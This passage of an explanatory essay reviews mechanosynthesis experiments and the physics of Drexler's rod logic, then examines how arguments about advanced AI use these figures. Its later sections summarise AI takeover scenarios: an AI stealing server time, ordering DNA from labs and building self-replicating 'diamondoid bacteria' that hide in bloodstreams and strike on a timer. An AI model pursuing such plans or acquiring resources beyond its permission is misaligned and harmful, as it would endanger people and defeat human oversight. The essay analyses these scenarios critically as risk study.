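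*Sub-kBT micro-electromechanical irreversible logic gate* (López-Suárez, 2016) reports a better test of low-energy switching. Voltages on two electrodes bent a tiny cantilever, and the position of its tip gave the OR of the inputs. The gate dissipated less than kT, so mechanical gates can operate in the energy range that Drexler assumed, though this one is larger than rod logic and has no sliding contacts.

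### Can anyone make the parts?

Mechanosynthesis began with moving single atoms. In 1990 Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer, at IBM, arranged 35 xenon atoms into the company's initials with a scanning tunnelling microscope, which senses a surface through a tiny electric current. The atoms merely rested on cold nickel. In 2003 a Japanese group used mechanical force alone to remove single silicon atoms from a crystal and put them back, at 78 K. Rintamaki considers this one of the most important experiments in the field because it showed that Drexler's kind of mechanosynthesis is possible. A 2008 theoretical study proposed a small set of molecular tools for building diamond, but as of 2024 Rintamaki knew of no published experiment that had directly followed it up.

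The newest results come from CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company whose researchers include Freitas and Merkle. In December 2025 it described a microscope that reverses the usual arrangement by moving the workpiece, a silicon chip with a flat tip, above tool molecules that stand upright on a silicon surface. Each molecule both images the chip and reacts with it.

In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) used an inverted-mode scanning tunneling microscope to place carbon atoms in pairs on hydrogen-coated silicon, in ultra-high vacuum at 4 K.

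1. A voltage removes two hydrogen atoms from the chip and leaves two reactive sites.
2. Another voltage strips a protective iodine atom from the tool and exposes a pair of carbon atoms at its end.
3. With the voltage off, the chip approaches the tool in steps of 0.05 nm until a carbon atom bonds to the silicon.
4. The chip withdraws. The bond between the carbon pair and the tool breaks, and the pair settles across the two sites.

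Cowie and colleagues repeated this to draw an X of nine pairs, or 18 atoms. They also added a second pair on top of a first to make a four-carbon chain, and built two such chains side by side. Their success rates for the four steps were:

| Step | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Place the first pair | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Extend one pair to four carbons | 45 of 49 | 92% |
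| Extend the other pair to four carbons | 27 of 32 | 84% |

Together these rates give about a 70 percent chance of finishing the eight-atom pattern without a fault.

In a companion paper on removing atoms, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) replaced a germanium atom in the tool with carbon, which strengthened the tool's hold on the carbon pair. They also shortened the tool's legs. The new tool pulled a silicon atom from the surface in all 163 attempts, 100 of them at 77 K. They used it to remove about ten atoms in sequence.

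The new structures are real progress, but they are still a long way from a diamondoid machine part. They are pairs and short chains on silicon, whereas each carbon atom in diamond bonds to four neighbours in a rigid three-dimensional lattice. Rintamaki listed five milestones on the way to atomically precise manufacturing, with three-dimensional structures second and motors third, and the chains are a first step towards the second.

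The required reliability is also much higher. Hogg and colleagues' joint contains 7,693 carbon atoms, so building it two atoms at a time would take about 3,850 transfers. For an even chance of an error-free build, fewer than about one transfer in 5,500 could fail, whereas one in fifteen failed in the first step above. Drexler's benchmark processor, at 10^-16 kg, would contain around five billion carbon atoms. Repairing errors along the way would relax this requirement, and Blue and colleagues removed some stray silicon atoms as a first form of correction. *Nanosystems* proposes that each device perform more than a million operations per second, whereas Cowie and colleagues stopped to take an image after every step of the approach.

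### The critics and the replies

Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the discovery of buckminsterfullerene, publicly disputed Drexler's claim that mechanosynthesis could work. In 2001 Smalley argued that a molecular assembler would have "fat fingers", because the many manipulators needed to control a reaction would not fit around it, and "sticky fingers", because atoms would stick to the manipulator. Drexler replied that his proposal needed far fewer manipulators than Smalley supposed, and that experimenters had already placed individual atoms. The exchange ended in 2003 without agreement.

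The Ottawa experiments support Drexler on both points, since one tool molecule can deliver its carbon and let go. They also show that Smalley identified a real engineering problem. On bare silicon, the original tool released its carbon in only 107 of 197 attempts, and it often pulled a silicon atom away instead. Whether a tool adds or removes an atom depends on which bond is weaker, and chemists have to work that out separately for each reaction.

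The physicist Richard Jones made a broader case in *Soft Machines* (2004). The machinery of living cells is flexible and uses thermal motion, and he doubted that scaled-down rigid engineering was the right model for the nanoscale. According to Rintamaki, Jones's specific objections concerned uncertainty in position, the feasibility of mechanosynthesis and the correction of errors, all of which *Nanosystems* already covers in detail. Rintamaki's reply is strongest on position, because stiffness does limit how far thermal motion displaces a part. On errors, calculations cannot replace measured failure rates, which researchers have for only a few reactions.

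Philip Moriarty, a physicist who works with probe microscopes, raised practical objections to Drexler's programme in a long correspondence with Chris Phoenix, one of its supporters. Moriarty wanted a sequence of reactions that an experimenter could carry out on real surfaces, which rearrange themselves, using tips whose structure is hard to control. Phoenix answered that a builder needs only a few reliable reactions that can be repeated many times. Moriarty also obtained British public funding to test mechanosynthesis in the laboratory.

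Later results support Moriarty's concern about surfaces. When Blue and colleagues removed two silicon atoms from neighbouring rows, the atoms left behind spontaneously formed a new bonded pair in a different place. Coating the silicon with hydrogen and exposing only chosen sites gave much better control, which supports Phoenix's view that careful preparation can make a few reactions dependable. Drexler's parts also have hydrogen on their surfaces, but a diamond part would need reactive sites at every stage of construction.

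The US National Research Council took a middle position in *A Matter of Size* (2006), its review of the national nanotechnology programme. It accepted that theorists could calculate the performance of such manufacturing systems, but judged that nobody could yet reliably predict their error rates, speed or thermodynamic efficiency. It recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations linked to the theoretical models. The success rates from Ottawa are data of this kind, but so far they cover only a handful of reactions on silicon at 77 K or below.

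## How arguments about advanced AI use the figures

Writers on advanced AI mostly accept that Drexler's machines are physically possible and ask what would follow. The dispute over friction matters to some of their arguments but barely affects others.

### A lower bound for future civilisations

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* (2003) that at least one of three statements is true: almost all civilisations like ours die out before they reach technological maturity, almost no mature civilisation runs many simulations of its ancestors, or human beings almost certainly live in such a simulation. The argument depends on mature civilisations having enormous computing power. To set a lower limit on that power, Bostrom used only mechanisms that physicists already understand. One example is Drexler's system "the size of a sugar cube", not counting cooling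 and power supply, which would perform 10^21 instructions per second. Another is a computer with the mass of a large planet, which would perform 10^42 operations per second.

Friction in the rods makes no difference to Bostrom's simulation argument, because the planet-sized computer it considers has far more capacity than the argument needs. Bostrom estimated that the human brain performs between 10^14 and 10^17 operations per second. If 100 billion people have lived for 50 years each, simulating all their brains at the higher figure takes about 1.5 × 10^37 operations, which the computer could perform in 15 microseconds. At rod logic's headline efficiency, it would draw 10^26 watts, about a quarter of the Sun's output. If gate losses were 1,000 times higher and the power stayed the same, the simulation would take 2 milliseconds.

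### Brains per cubic centimetre

Discussions of AI often express computing power in human-brain equivalents. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10^15 floating-point operations per second would be enough to match the brain, given the right software. His estimates based on the brain's known mechanisms ranged from 10^13 to 10^17.

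If we treat one instruction as equal to one operation for now, Drexler's one-cubic-centimetre computer has the computing power of a million brains on Carlsmith's middle estimate, and uses 100 kilowatts. Across Carlsmith's range, the number of brains runs from 10,000 to 100 million. If gate losses are 1,000 times higher, the middle estimate of a million brains falls to 8,000.

For comparison, Nvidia announced in January 2026 that each of its Rubin processors, due later that year, would perform up to 5 × 10^16 four-bit operations per second. If one draws about 2 kilowatts, it would perform up to 2.5 × 10^13 operations per joule.

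| Computer | Operations or instructions per joule | Brain equivalents at 100 kW | Power per brain equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rod logic, Drexler's losses | 10^16 | 1,000,000 | 0.1 W |
| Rod logic, gate losses 1,000 times higher | 8 × 10^13 | 8,000 | 12.5 W |
| AI chips of 2026, four-bit arithmetic | 2.5 × 10^13 | 2,500 | 40 W |

On these numbers, rod logic with high friction would be only about three times as efficient as existing chips, though it would take up the space of a sugar cube rather than a server rack. A human brain uses about 20 watts.

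However, the table mixes two units, instructions and floating-point operations. An instruction is one step of a program, such as adding two whole numbers, fetching a value from memory or jumping to another part of the program. A floating-point operation is one arithmetic operation on numbers written in a binary form of scientific notation. AI chips reach their highest speeds with four-bit numbers, which have at most 16 possible values. A single instruction on these chips can trigger thousands of multiplications. Drexler's benchmark processor is general-purpose and uses 60,000 zJ for every instruction, even a simple one.

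A fairer comparison is with another general-purpose processor. A large server processor of the mid-2020s has 192 cores and draws 500 watts. If each core completes three instructions per cycle at 3 GHz, the processor executes about 3.5 × 10^9 instructions per joule. Drexler's figure is about five million times higher, and it would still be over 20,000 times higher if gate losses were 1,000 times as large.

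The comparison can also be reversed, with rod logic doing the AI chip's job. Suppose a circuit that multiplies two four-bit numbers and adds the result to a running total takes 1,000 gates, including the same share of registers and overhead as the benchmark. Each multiply-and-add then uses a thousandth of the energy of an instruction, or 60 zJ. The AI chip uses about 80 million zJ, over a million times as much. With 1,000 times the gate losses, the rod-logic circuit would need about 13,000 zJ and still be about 6,000 times more efficient than the chip. This estimate favors rod logic because it leaves out the memory and long-distance data movement that account for much of a real chip's energy use. Even so, rod logic with high friction would have a much larger advantage than the table suggests.

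### Two meanings of hardware overhang

People who worry about a sudden jump in AI capabilities often refer to a hardware overhang. *Hardware overhang* (2018), by the research project AI Impacts, defines this as a situation in which enough computers to run many powerful AI systems already exist by the time somebody writes the software. The first powerful system would then soon have many copies. If the software came first, while computers were still too expensive, powerful AI would start out rare. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* describes a closely related case, in which better algorithms make existing computers far more productive.

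Rod logic does not affect an overhang of this kind, since no rod-logic computers exist. Spare capacity depends on how many chips people have built and how efficiently software uses them.

Other people use the term for the gap between present computers and what physical law permits. Drexler's calculation is relevant to that gap, and the comparison with server processors suggests that it is very large. But an AI would need a way to manufacture the better computers before it could exploit the gap.

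Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, put these stages in order in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). The paper sketches three possible futures that differ in how much an AI gains by using its abilities to improve itself. The fastest runs roughly as follows.

1. An AI rewrites its own software, or buys or steals time on existing servers. It has no need to build new chip factories.
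2. By the time those gains run out, it is capable enough to work out how proteins fold.
3. It emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, some of which deliver within 72 hours.
4. It uses the resulting proteins to build better versions of the ribosome, the molecular machine that makes proteins in living cells.
5. These lead to molecular nanotechnology, with which the AI starts to build much faster processors.

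DeepMind's AlphaFold, which is not a general AI, largely achieved the second step of Yudkowsky's sketch for single proteins in 2020. The sketch relies on existing hardware for the first four steps, and computers like Drexler's could appear only in the fifth. Rod logic therefore cannot explain how an AI becomes capable enough to invent atomically precise manufacturing, because making the rods requires that manufacturing.

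Once the factories existed, the gap could close quickly. Yudkowsky and a co-author have since written that Drexler's kind of technology would allow microscopic factories to double in number every hour. At that rate, one factory would become a million billion in about fifty hours. But the factories might not make rods, since a factory that can place nearly every atom might well be able to make much faster electronic devices.

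Molecular manufacturing could also arrive before powerful AI. Rod-logic computers would then create a hardware overhang, and developers might build AI by brute force even if they lacked the insight to build it with less computation. Umbrello and Baum (2018), in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, counted AI among six areas that atomically precise manufacturing might change dramatically, but cautioned that the technology might not be feasible. This order of events seemed more plausible when nanotechnology looked closer than powerful AI. By 2018, Drexler was remarking that people could once talk about advanced nanotechnology but not about advanced AI, and that the situation had since reversed.

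### Molecular machines as a means of takeover

The best-known takeover scenario makes little use of fast computers. In a 2022 essay, Yudkowsky described an AI that builds "diamondoid bacteria". These would replicate using sunlight and the carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen in the air, spread around the world, hide in people's bloodstreams and strike on a timer. He offered this as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do.

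Machines like these would need some form of control, but a slow computer might be enough. If friction falls in proportion to speed, a controller running at 1 MHz instead of 1 GHz would lose only 0.013 zJ per gate per cycle, even if drag on the rods were 1,000 times Drexler's estimate. The scenario therefore depends on whether anyone can build such machines and have them copy themselves outdoors, and hardly at all on how many instructions their computers can execute per joule.

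Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Nate Soares returned to the subject in 2025 with their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the book's online supplement, uses *Nanosystems* to argue that human technology is far from its physical limits. Living cells already contain molecular motors and general-purpose factories. Algae, for instance, are solar-powered machines a few thousandths of a millimetre across that can double in number in less than a day. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that evolution could not reach many better designs because it works by small changes that must each be useful, and because it builds mostly with proteins, whose folded shapes depend on weak forces. An engineer could use strong bonds throughout and make several changes at once.

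Yudkowsky and Soares use the rod-logic computer as an example of Drexler's caution. Four years after *Nanosystems*, Drexler and Merkle calculated that a different reversible computing design would release one ten-thousandth as much heat per operation. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that this later analysis was less conservative. The comparison does not settle the dispute over friction in the rods.

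The supplement also covers how quickly self-copying machines could spread. Freitas calculated that airborne replicators could black out the sky in under three days while consuming the biosphere. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this calculation mixes assumptions that err in opposite directions, and suggest that the true limit might be three hours or thirty days but is "almost surely not three years". These estimates don't include the time needed to invent the replicators. Yudkowsky and Soares's best guess is that a superintelligence could work out the engineering without a long period of experiments.

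The book itself does not rely on that guess. The takeover story in its second part assumes no general ability to manufacture with atomic precision, whether with ribosomes or by mechanosynthesis. Yudkowsky and Soares write that humanity would lose to a superintelligence even in a world without such technology, though they expect it would have it.

| Argument | Does it need rod logic's speed or efficiency? | Does it need atomically precise manufacturing? |
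|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's simulation argument | As one lower bound, with room to spare | Not necessarily; some way to build vast computers |
| Hardware overhang in existing computers | No | No |
| Hardware overhang relative to physical limits | Yes, as evidence of the size of the gap | Yes, if the better computer is made of rods |
| Yudkowsky's 2013 takeoff | No; faster processors come last | Yes, in the final steps |
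| "Diamondoid bacteria" | No, beyond simple control | Yes, or something close to it |
| The takeover story in the 2025 book | No | No |

Drexler's claims about manufacturing are narrower than some popular versions. He told the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, for its 2015 report on atomically precise manufacturing, that the concept does not include a "universal assembler" able to make any possible object. A factory that could make stiff machine parts would not necessarily be able to make a replicator that survives in the open air.

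### How quickly could an AI develop the technology?

A computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the takeover scenario in *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023). Most of the essay concerns the Nanofactory Collaboration, which Freitas and Merkle led from the early 2000s. They hoped to demonstrate mechanosynthesis, assemble complex structures and run many assembly tools in parallel by 2023, and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. Nearly all of the project's published work was theoretical. One paper simulated a tool for placing a pair of carbon atoms on diamond, and the germanium version failed four times out of five. In a later simulation by the project, it succeeded every time, which titotal found hard to believe. The simulations also showed that two such tools would fuse if their tips met.

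Moriarty's group was the only experimental one in the project. He told titotal that his team spent ten months on diamond and got only a few poorly resolved images of its surface, so they switched to silicon. The Ottawa experiments have since placed carbon pairs reliably, but also on silicon, not diamond. titotal guessed that, at the 2023 rate of research, Drexler-style nanofactories were at least 60 years away, if they were possible at all.

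titotal expected AI to help with simulations, image analysis and the positioning of atoms, but doubted that theory could replace experiments. Exact quantum calculations are practical only for small systems, and good approximations can take days or weeks on a supercomputer. Someone also has to order equipment, prepare samples and find out why attempts fail. An AI that depended on human technicians for this work would be limited to their pace, and replacing them would first require building an automated laboratory.

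A commenter replied that this addressed the wrong question, and that the important case was a million superintelligences working for a few years, with an obedient nation to do their physical work. The commenter argued that they would have plenty of good ideas but would be limited by either experimental data or computing power for simulations. The commenter thought an automated laboratory might take a year or two to build, and put the chance of some very powerful kind of nanofactory at about 50 percent, but called that number a wild guess. In reply, titotal doubted that a million such systems would exist or cooperate, and thought people would notice the project and raise the alarm.

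The disagreement is largely about how much of the work has to happen in the laboratory, one step after another. To fit 60 years of research into three, an AI would have to speed it up twentyfold. Even if thinking took no time, the experiments that nobody can hurry or run in parallel would have to account for no more than three of the 60 years. Yudkowsky and Soares expect superintelligences to think at least 10,000 times faster than humans on existing hardware, but faster thinking would not shorten the preparation of a sample that takes a day. The 60-year guess, however, is for a small and poorly funded field, where much of the delay comes from a lack of people and equipment that a large effort could supply. Nobody has measured how much of the time is due to these shortages and how much to experiments that can't be hurried, so confident forecasts of either days or decades go beyond the evidence.

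Some critics raise a chemical objection that more research could not simply overcome. A machine that feeds and copies itself must carry out many reactions, for which living things use flexible enzymes in water. Building diamond requires a vacuum and highly reactive ingredients that would destroy such enzymes. If a replicator needed enzymes anyway, it would be a cell burdened with rigid machinery, and stray molecules could jam the moving parts. The objection is serious for machines that must live on air and sunlight. It has less force against Drexler's factories, which would use purified ingredients, keep the working parts in a vacuum and replace enzymes with mechanically guided tools. Ribosomes prove that molecular machines can build other molecules to order, but no natural example shows that factories of stiff parts could do so in a vacuum.

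Both sides in the exchange over titotal's essay doubted that diamondoid would be the material. The commenter gave it a 5 percent chance, and titotal put its feasibility between 0 and 10 percent. Yudkowsky endorsed the commenter's reply and wrote that he now mostly preferred to say "covalently bonded" bacteria. titotal objected that all existing bacteria are full of covalent bonds, and that machines that assemble and release parts often need weak forces.

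The takeover scenario might still work with a different material, but Drexler's computing figures would not apply, because they depend on stiffness. Protein is roughly 300 times less stiff than diamond, so a protein rod of the same size would wobble thermally by about 0.25 nm instead of 0.014 nm. It would stray past the 0.7 nm error threshold a few times in every thousand, which is far too often for a processor that performs 10^15 gate operations per second.

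Defenders of the takeover argument can also make it without nanotechnology. One participant in *For FAI*, an online discussion about whether nanotechnology helps or harms the case for AI safety, pointed out that molecular nanotechnology was one of perhaps a dozen technologies an AI could use, so the chance that at least one would work was high. This is a fair reply to anyone who rejects the risk of takeover because diamondoid machines sound absurd, but it does not support estimates of future computing power, which depend on a particular device working.

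### Drexler's view of AI

Drexler disagrees with Yudkowsky about the kind of AI that would use these machines. In a 2018 talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, he argued that people had imagined advanced AI as a single agent with its own goals because, before modern AI, they could generalise only from humans. He expected AI to develop as a growing collection of services, each performing a limited task with limited time and resources. One of these services would develop new services, so the collection could eventually cover every task that people do.

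Drexler still expected rapid progress, because AI would automate more and more of AI research and so speed it up. But the improvements would be to a body of technology that many developers draw on, and no single system would have to aim to make itself more intelligent. His example of superintelligence without agency is a translation program that draws on extensive knowledge of history, chemistry and human motives only to translate text. Some services, such as self-driving cars, would be agents, but people would build them for particular purposes.

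One can therefore accept that AI could greatly accelerate work on molecular manufacturing and still reject the takeover scenarios. Drexler was more concerned about the people who would direct such capabilities. He thought human decision makers would gain a broad grasp of strategy sooner than AI systems would, and would know better how to avoid attention from intelligence agencies. But he also thought an AI system trained to maximise money, with open access to the internet and no checks on its behaviour, could lead to "some nasty scenarios".
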